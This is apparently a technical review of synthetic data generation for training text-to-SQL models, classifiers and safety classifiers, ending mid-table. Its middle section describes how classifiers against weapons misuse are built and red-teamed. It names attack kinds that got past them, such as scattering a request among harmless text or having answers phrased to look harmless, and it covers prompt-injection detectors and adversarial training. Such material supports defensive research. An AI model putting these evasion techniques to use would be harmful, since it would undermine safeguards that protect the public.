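If tuning on human preferences narrows a model's output, one remedy is to generate data with the untuned base model, which has only learned to predict text and follows instructions poorly. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, giving both the same kind of prompt with three examples to imitate. In 500 messages for 20 online discussion groups, the base model missed one group and the tuned model missed at least six. The base model's maths problems were also less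 alike, with an average embedding similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.42 for the tuned model's.

But base models make more mistakes. In one example, the base model wrote an unclear maths problem and then answered it wrongly. BARE therefore has a base model draft each example and a tuned model correct it while keeping the idea. The corrections barely changed the average similarity between examples.

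Zhu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter student on 1,000 maths problems from each version of the method and tested it on 500 GSM8K questions. Without this training, the student scored 21.8%.

| Model that wrote the draft | Not corrected | Corrected by tuned Llama | Corrected by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned Llama | 17.8% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| Base Llama | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

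Starting with the base model added between 4.4 and 5.0 points in every column. On 500 questions, a single difference of that size could be chance, but three similar ones are more convincing. Correcting the drafts helped more, adding about 7.5 points with Llama and 13 with GPT-4o. Training on the base model's varied but uncorrected drafts barely changed the student's score.

The generated problems imitate GSM8K, so these scores measure in-distribution accuracy. The all-Llama version of BARE did no better than the tuned model alone on two other tasks, answering questions about Wikipedia articles and predicting a program's output. Using GPT-4o for the corrections did help. The method also requires two generations per example and access to a base model, which sellers of closed models often don't provide.

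### Steering each request

A tuned model can still produce more varied output if the requests vary. One way is to list attributes that an example can have and let a program choose a value for each. For example, four levels of SQL complexity and nine styles of question give 36 combinations for every database. The program controls how common each type is, so the generator can't keep producing the type it would otherwise produce most often. But this only adds variety in the attributes that someone thought to list.

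Cai and colleagues' *Text2SQL-Flow* picks one of six ways to alter a seed query, such as adding conditions or changing what the query measures. When Cai and colleagues removed these one at a time, as they had with question styles, no score fell by more than 2.1 points. Keeping questions that didn't match their SQL lowered the score on Spider's test set by 3.2 points, and removing the worked reasoning from the training examples lowered it by 5.1. Within this method, no single source of variety mattered as much as correct question-SQL pairs and worked reasoning.

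Prompts can also vary the persona, the imagined author of the text. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write maths problems as different people, the average similarity between problems fell from 0.43 to 0.31, as low as the base model's. They attribute this mostly to incidental details. A problem about a baker counting loaves and one about an astronaut counting rocks can require the same calculation, but an embedding model will place them far apart.

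*Verbalized Sampling* attributes mode collapse to people's preference for familiar text and proposes asking for several answers at once, each with its probability. This encourages the model to give a range of answers rather than just the most typical one. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for several examples in one response, without probabilities, and average similarity fell from 0.43 to 0.35 for maths problems and from 0.57 to 0.36 for emails. But prompts designed to increase variety had mixed effects on the student models, and using GPT-4o to correct a small base model's drafts worked better on all four tasks they compared.

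### Remembering earlier batches

A list only prevents repetition within one response, not across separate requests. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, add a memory. Their program requests five items at a time and then does the following:

1. It reads the generator's own estimate of how likely another model would be to produce each item, and discards items rated at 10% or more.
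2. It compares the embedding of each remaining item with those of all the items accepted so far, and discards any with a similarity above 0.85.
3. It writes the next prompt, which lists recent items and overused ideas to avoid and shows how many items each category has. The prompt also includes one of four instructions in rotation, such as filling a neglected category or borrowing an idea from another industry.

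Generating 1,000 candidates this way cost $0.50 to $0.60 with GPT-5-mini. Without the method, 34% of the exam questions in the last 50 of 200 batches were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. With it, none were, but this was guaranteed because the duplicate test used the same 0.85 threshold as the filter. When measured with a different embedding model, the duplicate rate for sustainable packaging ideas was also zero, but it was only 0.8% without the method.

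The probability estimates seem to have little effect. GPT-5-mini rated 85% of its ordinary packaging ideas at 10% or more. When the prompt asked for ideas rated below 10%, the model rated almost all of them below 10%, and nearly all the items the program discarded were near-duplicates. The ratings were also almost unrelated to how typical an idea was, with a correlation of −0.065 between an idea's rating and its distance from the average idea.

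Some evidence suggests that the full method broadens the range of ideas. In each of three runs, a clustering program sorted the method's packaging ideas into 17 or 18 groups, compared with 2, 14 and 17 groups for ordinary prompting. But when the program could form groups as small as three ideas, ordinary prompting produced more groups.

The student results provide little evidence about how the classifiers would handle new inputs. Lingo and Chhajer trained classifiers to predict the category the generator had assigned to each item, and tested each classifier on held-out items from its own generated dataset. With a fixed number of categories, the method raised the score from 17.1 to 19.3 out of 100 for packaging and from 13.2 to 14.2 for writing prompts. For exam questions, it lowered the score from 83.8 to 12.7. The training set for exam questions had shrunk from 355 to 54 examples, partly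 because the ideas were spread over more categories. Repetition may also have made the ordinary dataset's test easier, since some of its test questions probably closely resembled training questions.

### Training the paraphraser to make bigger changes

Preference tuning can also make a generator's output more varied, if the training rewards variety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*, did this with DoAug, a paraphraser built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They first trained it on paraphrases by ChatGPT. For each of another set of sentences, they took five paraphrases and marked the one furthest from the original as preferred and the closest as rejected. The second round of training minimises

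−log σ(β[r(far) − r(close)]), where r(y) = log(new probability of y / old probability of y)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β again controls how far the model may drift. The loss falls as the model increasingly favours the distant paraphrase over the close one. During augmentation, DoAug also uses a program to keep only the most distant of several candidates. DeepSeek-V3 classified 97% of the paraphrases as valid.

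Wang and colleagues tested DoAug on 12 text classification datasets, with 1,200 examples from each and BERT as the student. They report an average relative gain in accuracy of 10.52%. Average accuracy rose from 67.6% to 73.6%. A prompt that forbids certain words reached 72.1%, as did an older method that masks random words and has BERT fill them in. The masking method's data was no more varied than the original dataset by the average of five diversity rankings, so variety can't explain its gain in accuracy.

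Another comparison supports this. DoAug normally picks seeds by how uncertain or unstable a classifier's predictions about them are, and drops the least useful examples. With GPT-2 and T5 as students on three of the datasets, choosing seeds at random instead lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 points, while removing both steps that favour distant paraphrases lowered it by 0.9. Seed selection therefore seems to matter much more than distant paraphrases. All 12 tests come from the same datasets as the seeds, so they don't measure OOD accuracy.

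### Mixing several source models

Different generators tend to produce different patterns, so combining their output might prevent any one pattern from dominating. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, using about 15,000 general questions that people had already answered. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the human answers, on answers from one Llama model, or on answers from four models that each answered a quarter of the questions.

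One measure of collapse was perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. The table shows the students' average perplexity on human answers they had not trained on. The source models were about the same size as the students.

| Student | Not fine-tuned | One source | Four sources | Human answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.33 | 11.04 | 6.88 | 4.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.94 | 5.86 | 4.42 | 3.68 |

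The 8B model became worse at predicting human text after training on its own answers, but better after training on answers from four models. Training on the four models' answers also tended to make word choice more varied within each response, though the average distance in meaning between responses didn't change significantly.

The number of sources may not explain the benefit. The single source was always a Llama model, and in this table it was the student itself, so the student might have benefited just as much from a single unfamiliar model, such as Qwen. Schaffelder and Gatt also didn't test whether the student answered questions correctly, which is different from predicting human text.

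They also report that fine-tuning on synthetic data lowered "adversarial robustness", by which they mean the ability to refuse harmful requests rather than the ability to cope with altered questions. Another language model scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. When the requests included tricks to get past a model's safeguards, fine-tuning of all kinds raised the average score by 0.97.

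On plain harmful requests, training on human answers raised the 8B model's harmfulness score by 1.93 and the 70B model's by 0.90, compared with averages of 0.06 and 0.01 for synthetic data. But synthetic data preserved the quality of the responses, which makes the harmful ones more usable. Mixing sources did not reliably make the models safer. On requests that used tricks, it reduced harmful responses when the source models were small, but increased them in the 70B model when the sources were medium-sized or large.

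### Generating new databases

More varied wording can't teach a student much about kinds of database that its seeds lack. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OMNISQL*, generated the databases too, starting from tables found on the web:

1. Filter 1.3 million web tables down to 19,935 by removing small, repetitive, non-English or uninformative ones.
2. For each table, have a language model imagine a business that would use it and design a database with about ten tables. A second prompt adds columns and missing keys. This produced 16,583 working databases.
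3. Request 300 SQL queries for each database. A program randomly chooses the complexity, some SQL functions to suggest and the number of columns to return.
4. Discard queries that fail, take too long or differ from another only in their values. This cut about 5 million queries to 2.5 million.
5. Turn each query into a question in one of nine styles, such as formal, vague or metaphorical. Of several versions, keep the one closest in meaning to the others.
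6. Write eight worked solutions, group them by the result of their SQL, and keep one from the largest group.

Twelve open models generated the data, so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. In the last step, the SQL in a worked solution sometimes differs from the original query and can replace it. Li and colleagues found that the new SQL often matched the question better. But the design prompt specifies only two example rows per table, so different queries are likely to return the same results by chance.

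They then trained student models of three sizes on the generated data together with the training sets of Spider and BIRD. Each pair of scores in the table shows accuracy before and after this training. Spider-Syn uses a stricter check than the other tests because it compares results on several databases.

| Test | Questions | 7B | 14B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 2,147 | 82.2% → 87.9% | 86.6% → 88.3% | 87.5% → 87.6% |
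| BIRD | 1,534 | 50.9% → 63.9% | 61.5% → 64.2% | 64.5% → 64.5% |
| Spider-Syn | 1,034 | 63.1% → 69.7% | 68.2% → 69.0% | 69.9% → 69.7% |
| ScienceBenchmark | 299 | 45.2% → 50.2% | 52.2% → 56.9% | 54.8% → 57.2% |
| EHRSQL | 1,008 | 24.3% → 34.9% | 31.6% → 39.9% | 36.4% → 42.4% |
| Spider 2.0 (SQLite questions) | 135 | 1.5% → 10.4% | 5.9% → 10.4% | 5.9% → 11.9% |

The last three tests are out-of-distribution. ScienceBenchmark covers research policy, astrophysics and cancer research; EHRSQL covers hospital records; and Spider 2.0 contains very long queries from businesses. The 32B student gained almost nothing on the first three tests but improved on all of the last three. The one-instruction rewrites had the opposite effect, improving a perturbation test and hurting an independent one.

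The generated data accounts for only part of the improvement. When Li and colleagues trained the 7B model on only Spider and BIRD, it scored 43.8% on ScienceBenchmark and 31.4% on EHRSQL. The generated data added 6.4 points to the first score and 3.5 to the second, and those 3.5 points were about a third of the total gain on EHRSQL. Some of the gain also reflects more consistent answers. When the 7B model answered each EHRSQL question eight times and only the most common result was scored, training raised its score by only 3.1 points, from 36.9% to 40.0%.

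Scores fell on one test, Spider-DK, whose questions depend on unstated common knowledge. The 14B student dropped from 73.6% to 72.9% and the 32B student from 78.3% to 76.1%. Li and colleagues suggest generating questions that need such knowledge, which would mean adding another style to the list.

### Millions of new examples or thousands close to the seeds

Cai and colleagues argue that this data "diverges significantly from real-world applications" and that modest gains require enormous amounts of it. Their own method stays closer to existing examples by altering queries from the training sets of Spider, BIRD and EHRSQL, then having GPT-4o write a question for each new query. Each of the 75,386 examples took about 4,900 tokens to make, and the full set cost roughly $900 at the price they list.

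They trained the same 7B model on their data and on an equally large random sample of OmniSQL's. The last column shows the scores of Li and colleagues' 7B student, trained on the full 2.5 million examples plus Spider and BIRD.

| Test | Sample of OmniSQL's data | Cai and colleagues' data | Full OmniSQL training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 81.6% | 85.1% | 87.9% |
| BIRD | 53.2% | 56.8% | 63.9% |
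| EHRSQL | 34.6% | 53.7% | 34.9% |

Some of the seeds came from the training sets of EHRSQL, Spider and BIRD, so every test in the table favours data made from those seeds, including the EHRSQL test with its 19-point gain. Cai and colleagues base their remark about real-world use on another experiment, in which a model chose example queries to include in GPT-4o's prompt, but that experiment also used Spider and BIRD. Both comparisons show that OmniSQL's data is less like these benchmarks, but neither shows whether it is less like what users ask. The choice of generator may matter too, since GPT-4o wrote one dataset and mostly smaller open models wrote the other.

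Their criticism of the volume of data is better supported. On EHRSQL, an independent test for the OmniSQL students, the student trained on a 3% sample of the data did as well as the one trained on the full set. The student trained on the full set, which had 2.4 million more examples, did much better on BIRD, but that set also included BIRD's own examples. Different teams trained the two students, so a small benefit from the extra data could have gone unnoticed.

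The comparison also lacks a student trained only on the original seeds. Adding those seeds to Cai and colleagues' data raised the EHRSQL score from 53.7% to 61.2%, so real examples from the target databases still added something the generated ones lacked. This favours starting from real questions about the target database if they already exist. Li and colleagues' approach is more relevant when the future databases are unknown.

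RingSQL lies between the two. It improved a student's score on BIRD using templates and a few style examples from Spider. Its gain can't be ranked against the other results because the students and training procedures differ and each team evaluated its own data. A fairer test would train the same student separately on an equal number of examples from each method, then test it on databases that supplied none of the seeds, such as ScienceBenchmark's.

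## Training safety classifiers on generated attacks

A safety classifier, which reads the messages to and from a language model and blocks dangerous ones, has to handle some users who deliberately look for messages it gets wrong. People who query a database rarely look for such mistakes, because they want the right answer. In the earlier illustration, a rare type made up 2% of the real examples, so a student that failed on all of them would lose only two points of accuracy. If a safety classifier had a similar gap, an attacker who found it could send only messages of that type, and the classifier would misjudge all of them.

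A high average score is therefore less reassuring here. If a classifier blocks 95% of attacks and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, someone who tries 20 different attacks has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts resemble each other, which lowers that chance, but attackers also learn from their failures, which raises it. A classifier can stop more attacks by blocking more messages, but then it also blocks more legitimate users.

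### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built classifiers to stop people from getting help with weapons of mass destruction. Its generator starts from written rules instead of seed examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

1. Write a "constitution", which lists harmful and harmless topics. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes common medications and school chemistry.
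2. Have a language model write queries for the topics on both lists. This generator has learned to be helpful but has not learned to refuse.
3. Have the same model write harmful and harmless answers to the queries.
4. Have another model remove refusals, which even this generator sometimes produces. A refusal that carries the label "harmful" would be label noise.
5. Translate and paraphrase the examples, vary the instructions around them, and apply known ways of disguising a request, both alone and in combination.

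The last step keeps each example's label, as a reworded text-to-SQL question keeps its gold SQL. The training set also includes ordinary harmless messages. One classifier is then trained to classify the user's input and another the model's output. The output classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

### Blocked attacks and false refusals

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and these results apply only to the first, a prototype. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to break it, with rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype would have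 refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

The second version, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics, covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 of the 5,000 in the sample, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It also blocked more attacks than a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that Sharma and colleagues had only prompted to act as the classifier.

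The automated test contained 5,681 attacks that used disguises missing from the training data, including some entirely new ones. The list was fixed, so nobody was adapting the attacks to the classifiers. The output classifier did better on these attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar disguises often garbled Claude's answers, which made the answers look more suspicious. If so, the unfamiliar disguises made the test easier in some respects.

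False refusals were much more common near the forbidden subject. Claude on its own refused 3.6% of users' harmless chemistry conversations, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer false refusals.

### More attacks, and more harmless examples

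Sharma and colleagues varied the amount of generated data and the number of ways of altering it. More data made the classifiers substantially better at catching attacks for a given rate of false refusals, and more kinds of alteration generally helped too. They tested the kinds of alteration with a quarter of the usual training data, so the result is weaker evidence about whether variety still helps when the training set is large.

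The harmless list mattered at least as much. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples generated from it but kept the ordinary harmless messages, the classifiers became much worse at catching attacks. Including the generated examples improved robustness by over 40%. They help because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to keep false refusals down, and more attacks then score below it.

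The harmless list covers ordinary chemistry, ordinary subjects other than chemistry, and harmful subjects other than chemistry, such as fraud. Removing any of the three made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. In preliminary experiments, adding harmless topics that an earlier version had wrongly blocked reduced false refusals. This is similar to LLM2LLM, which generates new examples from a student model's errors.

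For the prototype, a language model also invented new attacks from descriptions of known ones, and training on them improved the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues left this data out of the second version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with it were too close to the harmful topics, which made the labels noisy. They also warn that low-quality attacks can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack works on a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

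### The successor system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first looked for attacks that the earlier system missed and found two broad kinds. One scatters a request among harmless-looking material, and the other gets the model to phrase its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the question.

The main fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Cunningham and colleagues trained it the same way as the old input classifier, on the same kind of generated data. Adding more paraphrases would not let an output classifier use the question, because the question is not part of its input.

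They then reduced the computation needed in two steps. First, they used a small classifier to screen every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Then, in the final system, they screened with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that adds almost no computation because it uses the protected model's internal activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

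In the table, a serious gap means an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious gaps found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
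| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The overhead clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, a split at least this favourable to the last one would still occur by chance about one time in seven. The test questions, the rewards and the protected models also changed between them. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

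No participant in the reward programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two systems. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort, so the number of gaps found depends on who tests the system.

Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the generated examples did not improve it further. But combining it with a larger classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone. Although both had learned from the same kind of data, their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. A second type of model can therefore catch some attacks that the first misses, even without a different kind of training data.

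Cunningham and colleagues also warn that relying only on synthetic tests can make developers overfit to a narrow set of cases, and they recommend regular human red-teaming. Automated attacks have improved since then. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met its goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as all the participants in its reward programme combined. The comparison used its classifiers for biological weapons.

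Another way to find gaps is to look at real conversations, which can contain kinds of misuse that nobody thought to put in the written rules. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude judge the safety of each conversation just after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

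### A perfect score, then 85 misses out of 100

A classifier trained on a narrower set of attacks can look perfect and still be nearly useless against new ones. In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) give an example from prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a language model is processing. They fine-tuned Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta with only 86 million parameters.

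| Detector | Test prompts | Attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | Original dataset | 59% |
| After fine-tuning | Original dataset | 0% |
| After fine-tuning | Same structure, changed content | 85% |

The fine-tuned detector classified every prompt in the original dataset correctly, then missed 85 of 100 attacks that kept the same structure but changed the content. It raised no false alarms on either set. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its training data, which is probably right. They mention no separate training and test sets, so the detector may have scored perfectly on the original dataset by remembering prompts it had already seen.

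This is weaker evidence about generated data than it might appear. Wang and colleagues describe the training examples as "task-level semantic data", consisting of a text, a label and some reasoning, but don't say that a language model wrote them. They also don't report how the original detector did on the changed attacks. It might have missed 85% of those too, in which case fine-tuning didn't affect how well it recognised new attacks.

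In their main experiments, DataSentinel, another fine-tuned detector, also missed no attacks on its own benchmark but missed 49% on AgentDojo, a benchmark from a different team. Their own method, PromptSleuth, missed 3.4% on AgentDojo. It prompts GPT-5-mini to check whether a user's request fits the task that the system is meant to perform. This requires no training on attacks, but it does require a capable model, and a response took 13.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 for a minimal request without the check.

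### Covering the range of ordinary prompts

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) try to make the language model itself refuse harmful requests, without a separate classifier. They want to improve a form of adversarial training in which a program looks for the most damaging small change to each training prompt, and the model then learns to refuse the changed version. This protects the model against prompts similar to those it trained on, but a request it refuses may still succeed if someone translates it or puts it in the past tense.

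Their diagnosis separates two sources of error. What matters is the average worst-case loss over all the prompts that people could naturally write:

R = E[max L(x + δ, y)]

Here x is a prompt, y a harmful answer, δ a small change and L the loss. The maximum is over the possible changes, and the average E is over natural pairs of prompts and answers. Earlier methods focused mainly on finding the worst δ, but averaged over a small, fixed set of prompts.

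Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) replaces that fixed set with samples from a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it predicts an answer from a prompt. A diffusion model can fill in any missing part of a text, including the prompt that would come before a given answer. The method has four steps:

1. Take a harmful answer for each of 100 behaviours from an existing dataset.
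2. Have the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts that could have led to each answer.
3. Try them on the model that needs protecting, and keep the 16 for each behaviour that work best.
4. Train the model to refuse these 1,600 prompts, while a program adds the most damaging changes to the numbers that represent their words. Ordinary conversations in the training set help to preserve its other behaviour.

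Hu and colleagues prove that the loss on the diffusion model's prompts differs from R by at most 2Mε, where M is a bound on the size of the loss and ε is the average distance between the diffusion model's prompts and natural ones. But they don't measure ε, and the proof doesn't cover the third step, which keeps only 1.6% of the prompts. The proof supports the idea of using better samples but doesn't guarantee that these samples are good enough.

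They tested the models on 100 harmful requests with five kinds of attack. The table shows how many requests succeeded. The last column is the score on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. A higher score means a more helpful model.

| Model and training | Diffusion-written prompts | Most successful other attack | Any of the five | XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
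| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 98 | 99 | 100 | 66.0% |
| Worst-case changes only | 88 | 13 | 88 | 46.4% |
| MixAT, best earlier method | 77 | 4 | 77 | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 23 | 88 | 88 | 53.6% |
| DAT | 32 | 8 | 36 | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no extra training | 99 | 98 | 100 | 74.8% |
| Worst-case changes only | 92 | 14 | 93 | 54.4% |
| MixAT, best earlier method | 75 | 5 | 75 | 38.8% |
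| DAT | 14 | 5 | 18 | 46.4% |

DAT more than halves the number of requests that any attack can get through. But it beats MixAT overall only because of the first column, where the attack uses the same diffusion technique that produced DAT's training prompts. EvoSchema's tests had the same weakness. None of the five attacks specifically tests translation or the past tense, the two failures that motivated DAT.

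Training Llama only on diffusion-written prompts gave it uneven coverage. It resisted most prompts of this kind, but 88 requests still succeeded when the attack made random changes to the text. Llama needed training on both the wider range of prompts and the worst-case changes.

Two further experiments on Llama tested the number and quality of prompts separately. Increasing the number of diffusion prompts for each behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues used the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. A single effective prompt for each behaviour was therefore more useful than the 16 least effective ones, which fits Sharma and colleagues' advice to check that generated attacks work.

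DAT made both models refuse more legitimate questions, lowering Llama's XSTest score by about 20 points and Qwen's by 28. Worst-case changes alone lowered Llama's score just as much, whereas the diffusion prompts accounted for eight points of Qwen's drop. DAT hardly affected Llama's general knowledge, but Qwen's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 86.2% to 81.6%. Because DAT changes the language model itself, these side effects can reach any answer it gives, whereas a separate classifier can only block answers. Conversely, Schaffelder and Gatt found that fine-tuning a model for general usefulness weakened its refusals.

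## Testing whether the augmented model handles new inputs better

A student model can score higher after augmentation because it handles new inputs better, because the test resembles the generated examples, or because it trained for longer. Separating these explanations requires several test sets and several other student models for comparison.

### Four test sets, from familiar to unfamiliar

Suppose a team has trained a text-to-SQL student on reworded questions and renamed columns. It should test the student on four kinds of data, in this order:

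1. The original test set, to check that the student can still do what it could do before.
2. Test questions with the same kinds of perturbation as the training data, on databases the student has not seen. If accuracy doesn't rise here, the student hasn't learned what the examples were meant to teach, and there is little point in going on.
3. Kinds of perturbation that the team deliberately left out of training, such as merged tables.
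4. Questions that other people collected independently, about other databases. Two or more sources are better than one, because any single source has its own quirks.

Evaluators should also run the unaugmented student on all four tests. For a safety classifier, they need to run each test twice, once with attacks and once with harmless messages.

A gain on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a gain on another. Training Code Llama on column changes barely helped it handle added tables, and training T5-3B on one-instruction rewrites helped it on reworded questions but hurt it on GeoQuery. A held-out test can also be easy to make. Changing the content of familiar attacks was enough to reveal the prompt-injection detector's weakness.

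In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on different amounts of MultiNLI, then trained the resulting models further on up to 73,080 examples, either real or generated. They evaluated the models on MultiNLI's own test and on HANS, a less familiar test that detects whether a model answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. On MultiNLI's test, models that had started with little data gained about as much from generated examples as from real ones, provided there were enough of them. On HANS, real examples usually helped more or did less harm. The generator was trained on all of MultiNLI, so its examples drew on far more real data than most of the models had seen.

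### Students to compare it with

Five comparisons help to rule out simpler explanations for a gain:

- The same student without augmentation, tuned just as carefully.
- A student trained on repeated copies of the real examples, so that it takes as many training steps. If it does equally well, the new text added nothing.
- A student trained on cheap alterations of the real examples, such as random synonyms.
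- A student trained on the same number of additional real examples, which shows how far the generated ones fall short. A team with no spare examples can set aside part of its labelled data for this.
- The generator doing the task itself. If it is more accurate and the team can afford to run it, there may be no need for a student.

Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, made all of these comparisons except the last. They started with about 10 or 20 labelled examples from each of five text classification datasets, added ten times as many from each source, and trained BERT 15 times per setting. The table shows scores averaged over the five datasets. For tasks with more than two categories, the score is macro F1, which scores each category separately and weights them equally.

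| Added to the real examples | Starting with 10 | Starting with 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Copies of the same examples | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Random word changes | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Paraphrases by ChatGPT | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| New examples by ChatGPT, after seeing three real ones | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| More real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Random word changes and paraphrases did about as well as plain copies. New examples helped, but on average they gave only 64% of the gain from real examples when training started with 10 examples, and 35% when it started with 20. Results varied widely between tasks. When training started with 10 film reviews, ChatGPT's new examples raised accuracy from 62.4% to 87.7%, more than additional real reviews did. On ironic tweets, they lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 49.2%, while real tweets raised it to 62.4%.

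Earlier studies reported gains from augmentation with simple word changes, but Piedboeuf and Langlais attribute those gains to poorly trained baselines. With longer training and better settings, BERT without augmentation scored 66.8 on a set of short spoken-style commands, up from 48.6 in earlier work. Poorly trained baselines could also explain some of the large gains in the LLM2LLM experiments.

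*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write up to 200 examples per category in 11 languages. Smaller models that used these examples beat the generator by about 10 points on average, but one fine-tuned to classify sentiment in English and German scored about five points below it. The comparison favoured the smaller models, because the generator saw ten real examples when writing the data but none when doing the task itself.

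Pecher and colleagues also trained students on human-labelled examples. With up to roughly 100 examples, these worked about as well as generated ones. With 400, the students trained on human labels were up to 10 points ahead in the languages with less available text, and up to 5 points ahead in English and German.

### Whether a language model beats cheaper augmentation

*LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2024) is the largest comparison, with 267,300 training runs. It used six datasets of news, reviews and user requests, with 5 to 100 seed examples per category. GPT-3.5 or an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model paraphrased the seeds. The study trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, either in full or with QLoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The best of the cheaper, established methods was contextual insertion,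 in which BERT adds plausible words at random places in a sentence.

For each combination of settings, they tested whether the two methods gave significantly different accuracy:

| Training | Paraphrases better | No significant difference | Insertion better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 242 | 399 | 43 |
| QLoRA | 219 | 275 | 190 |

The middle column shows half the published number of ties. The published table appears to count every tie twice, since halving the ties gives each dataset the same total throughout. With full training, the methods usually tied, but paraphrases won most of the other comparisons. The advantage was smaller for RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three students, where paraphrases won 51 comparisons and insertion won 25. With QLoRA, insertion worked better for RoBERTa, winning 72 comparisons to 49.

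Paraphrases helped most with 5 to 20 seeds per category. Where they beat insertion under full training, they improved accuracy by 2 to 11% with that many seeds and by 0.5 to 4% with 30 or more. Writing 15 variants of each of 100 seeds per category cost about $5 with a language model and $0.30 with insertion. Cegin and colleagues conclude that language models are worth the cost only with 5 to 20 seeds. The accuracy results support using them mainly in that range, but the cost argument is weak at this scale, because even a small gain could be worth $5. All the test data came from the same dataset as the seeds, so the study doesn't measure accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs.

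In *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, Inoshita (2026) tested 11 methods on seven datasets, most of which had many categories or categories of very unequal size. Each student was a DistilBERT model trained on 5,000 real examples and about as many added ones, with five random seeds per setting. The reference method, EmbSMOTE, picks a point between two examples of the same category in embedding space and adds the real training text closest to that point, so it only repeats real examples.

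Six existing methods based on language models, including LLM2LLM, beat this repetition significantly in only 2 of 42 comparisons, tied in 16 and lost in 24. On a dataset of 28 emotions, where the largest category had over 500 times as many examples as the smallest, the student's macro F1 was 0.292 with repetition, 0.257 with the best of the six methods, and 0.182 without augmentation.

The gain from repetition probably comes from longer training or from showing rare categories more often. Every student made three passes over its training set, so augmentation doubled the number of training steps. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for how augmentation with language models compares with repeating examples than for how augmentation compares with no augmentation.

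Inoshita also varied the number of real examples, but only on a dataset of 13 emotions. CIEGAD, in the fourth column, uses a language model to write examples for clusters of similar texts.

| Real examples | Repeated real texts | Random punctuation | CIEGAD | Paraphrases by a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
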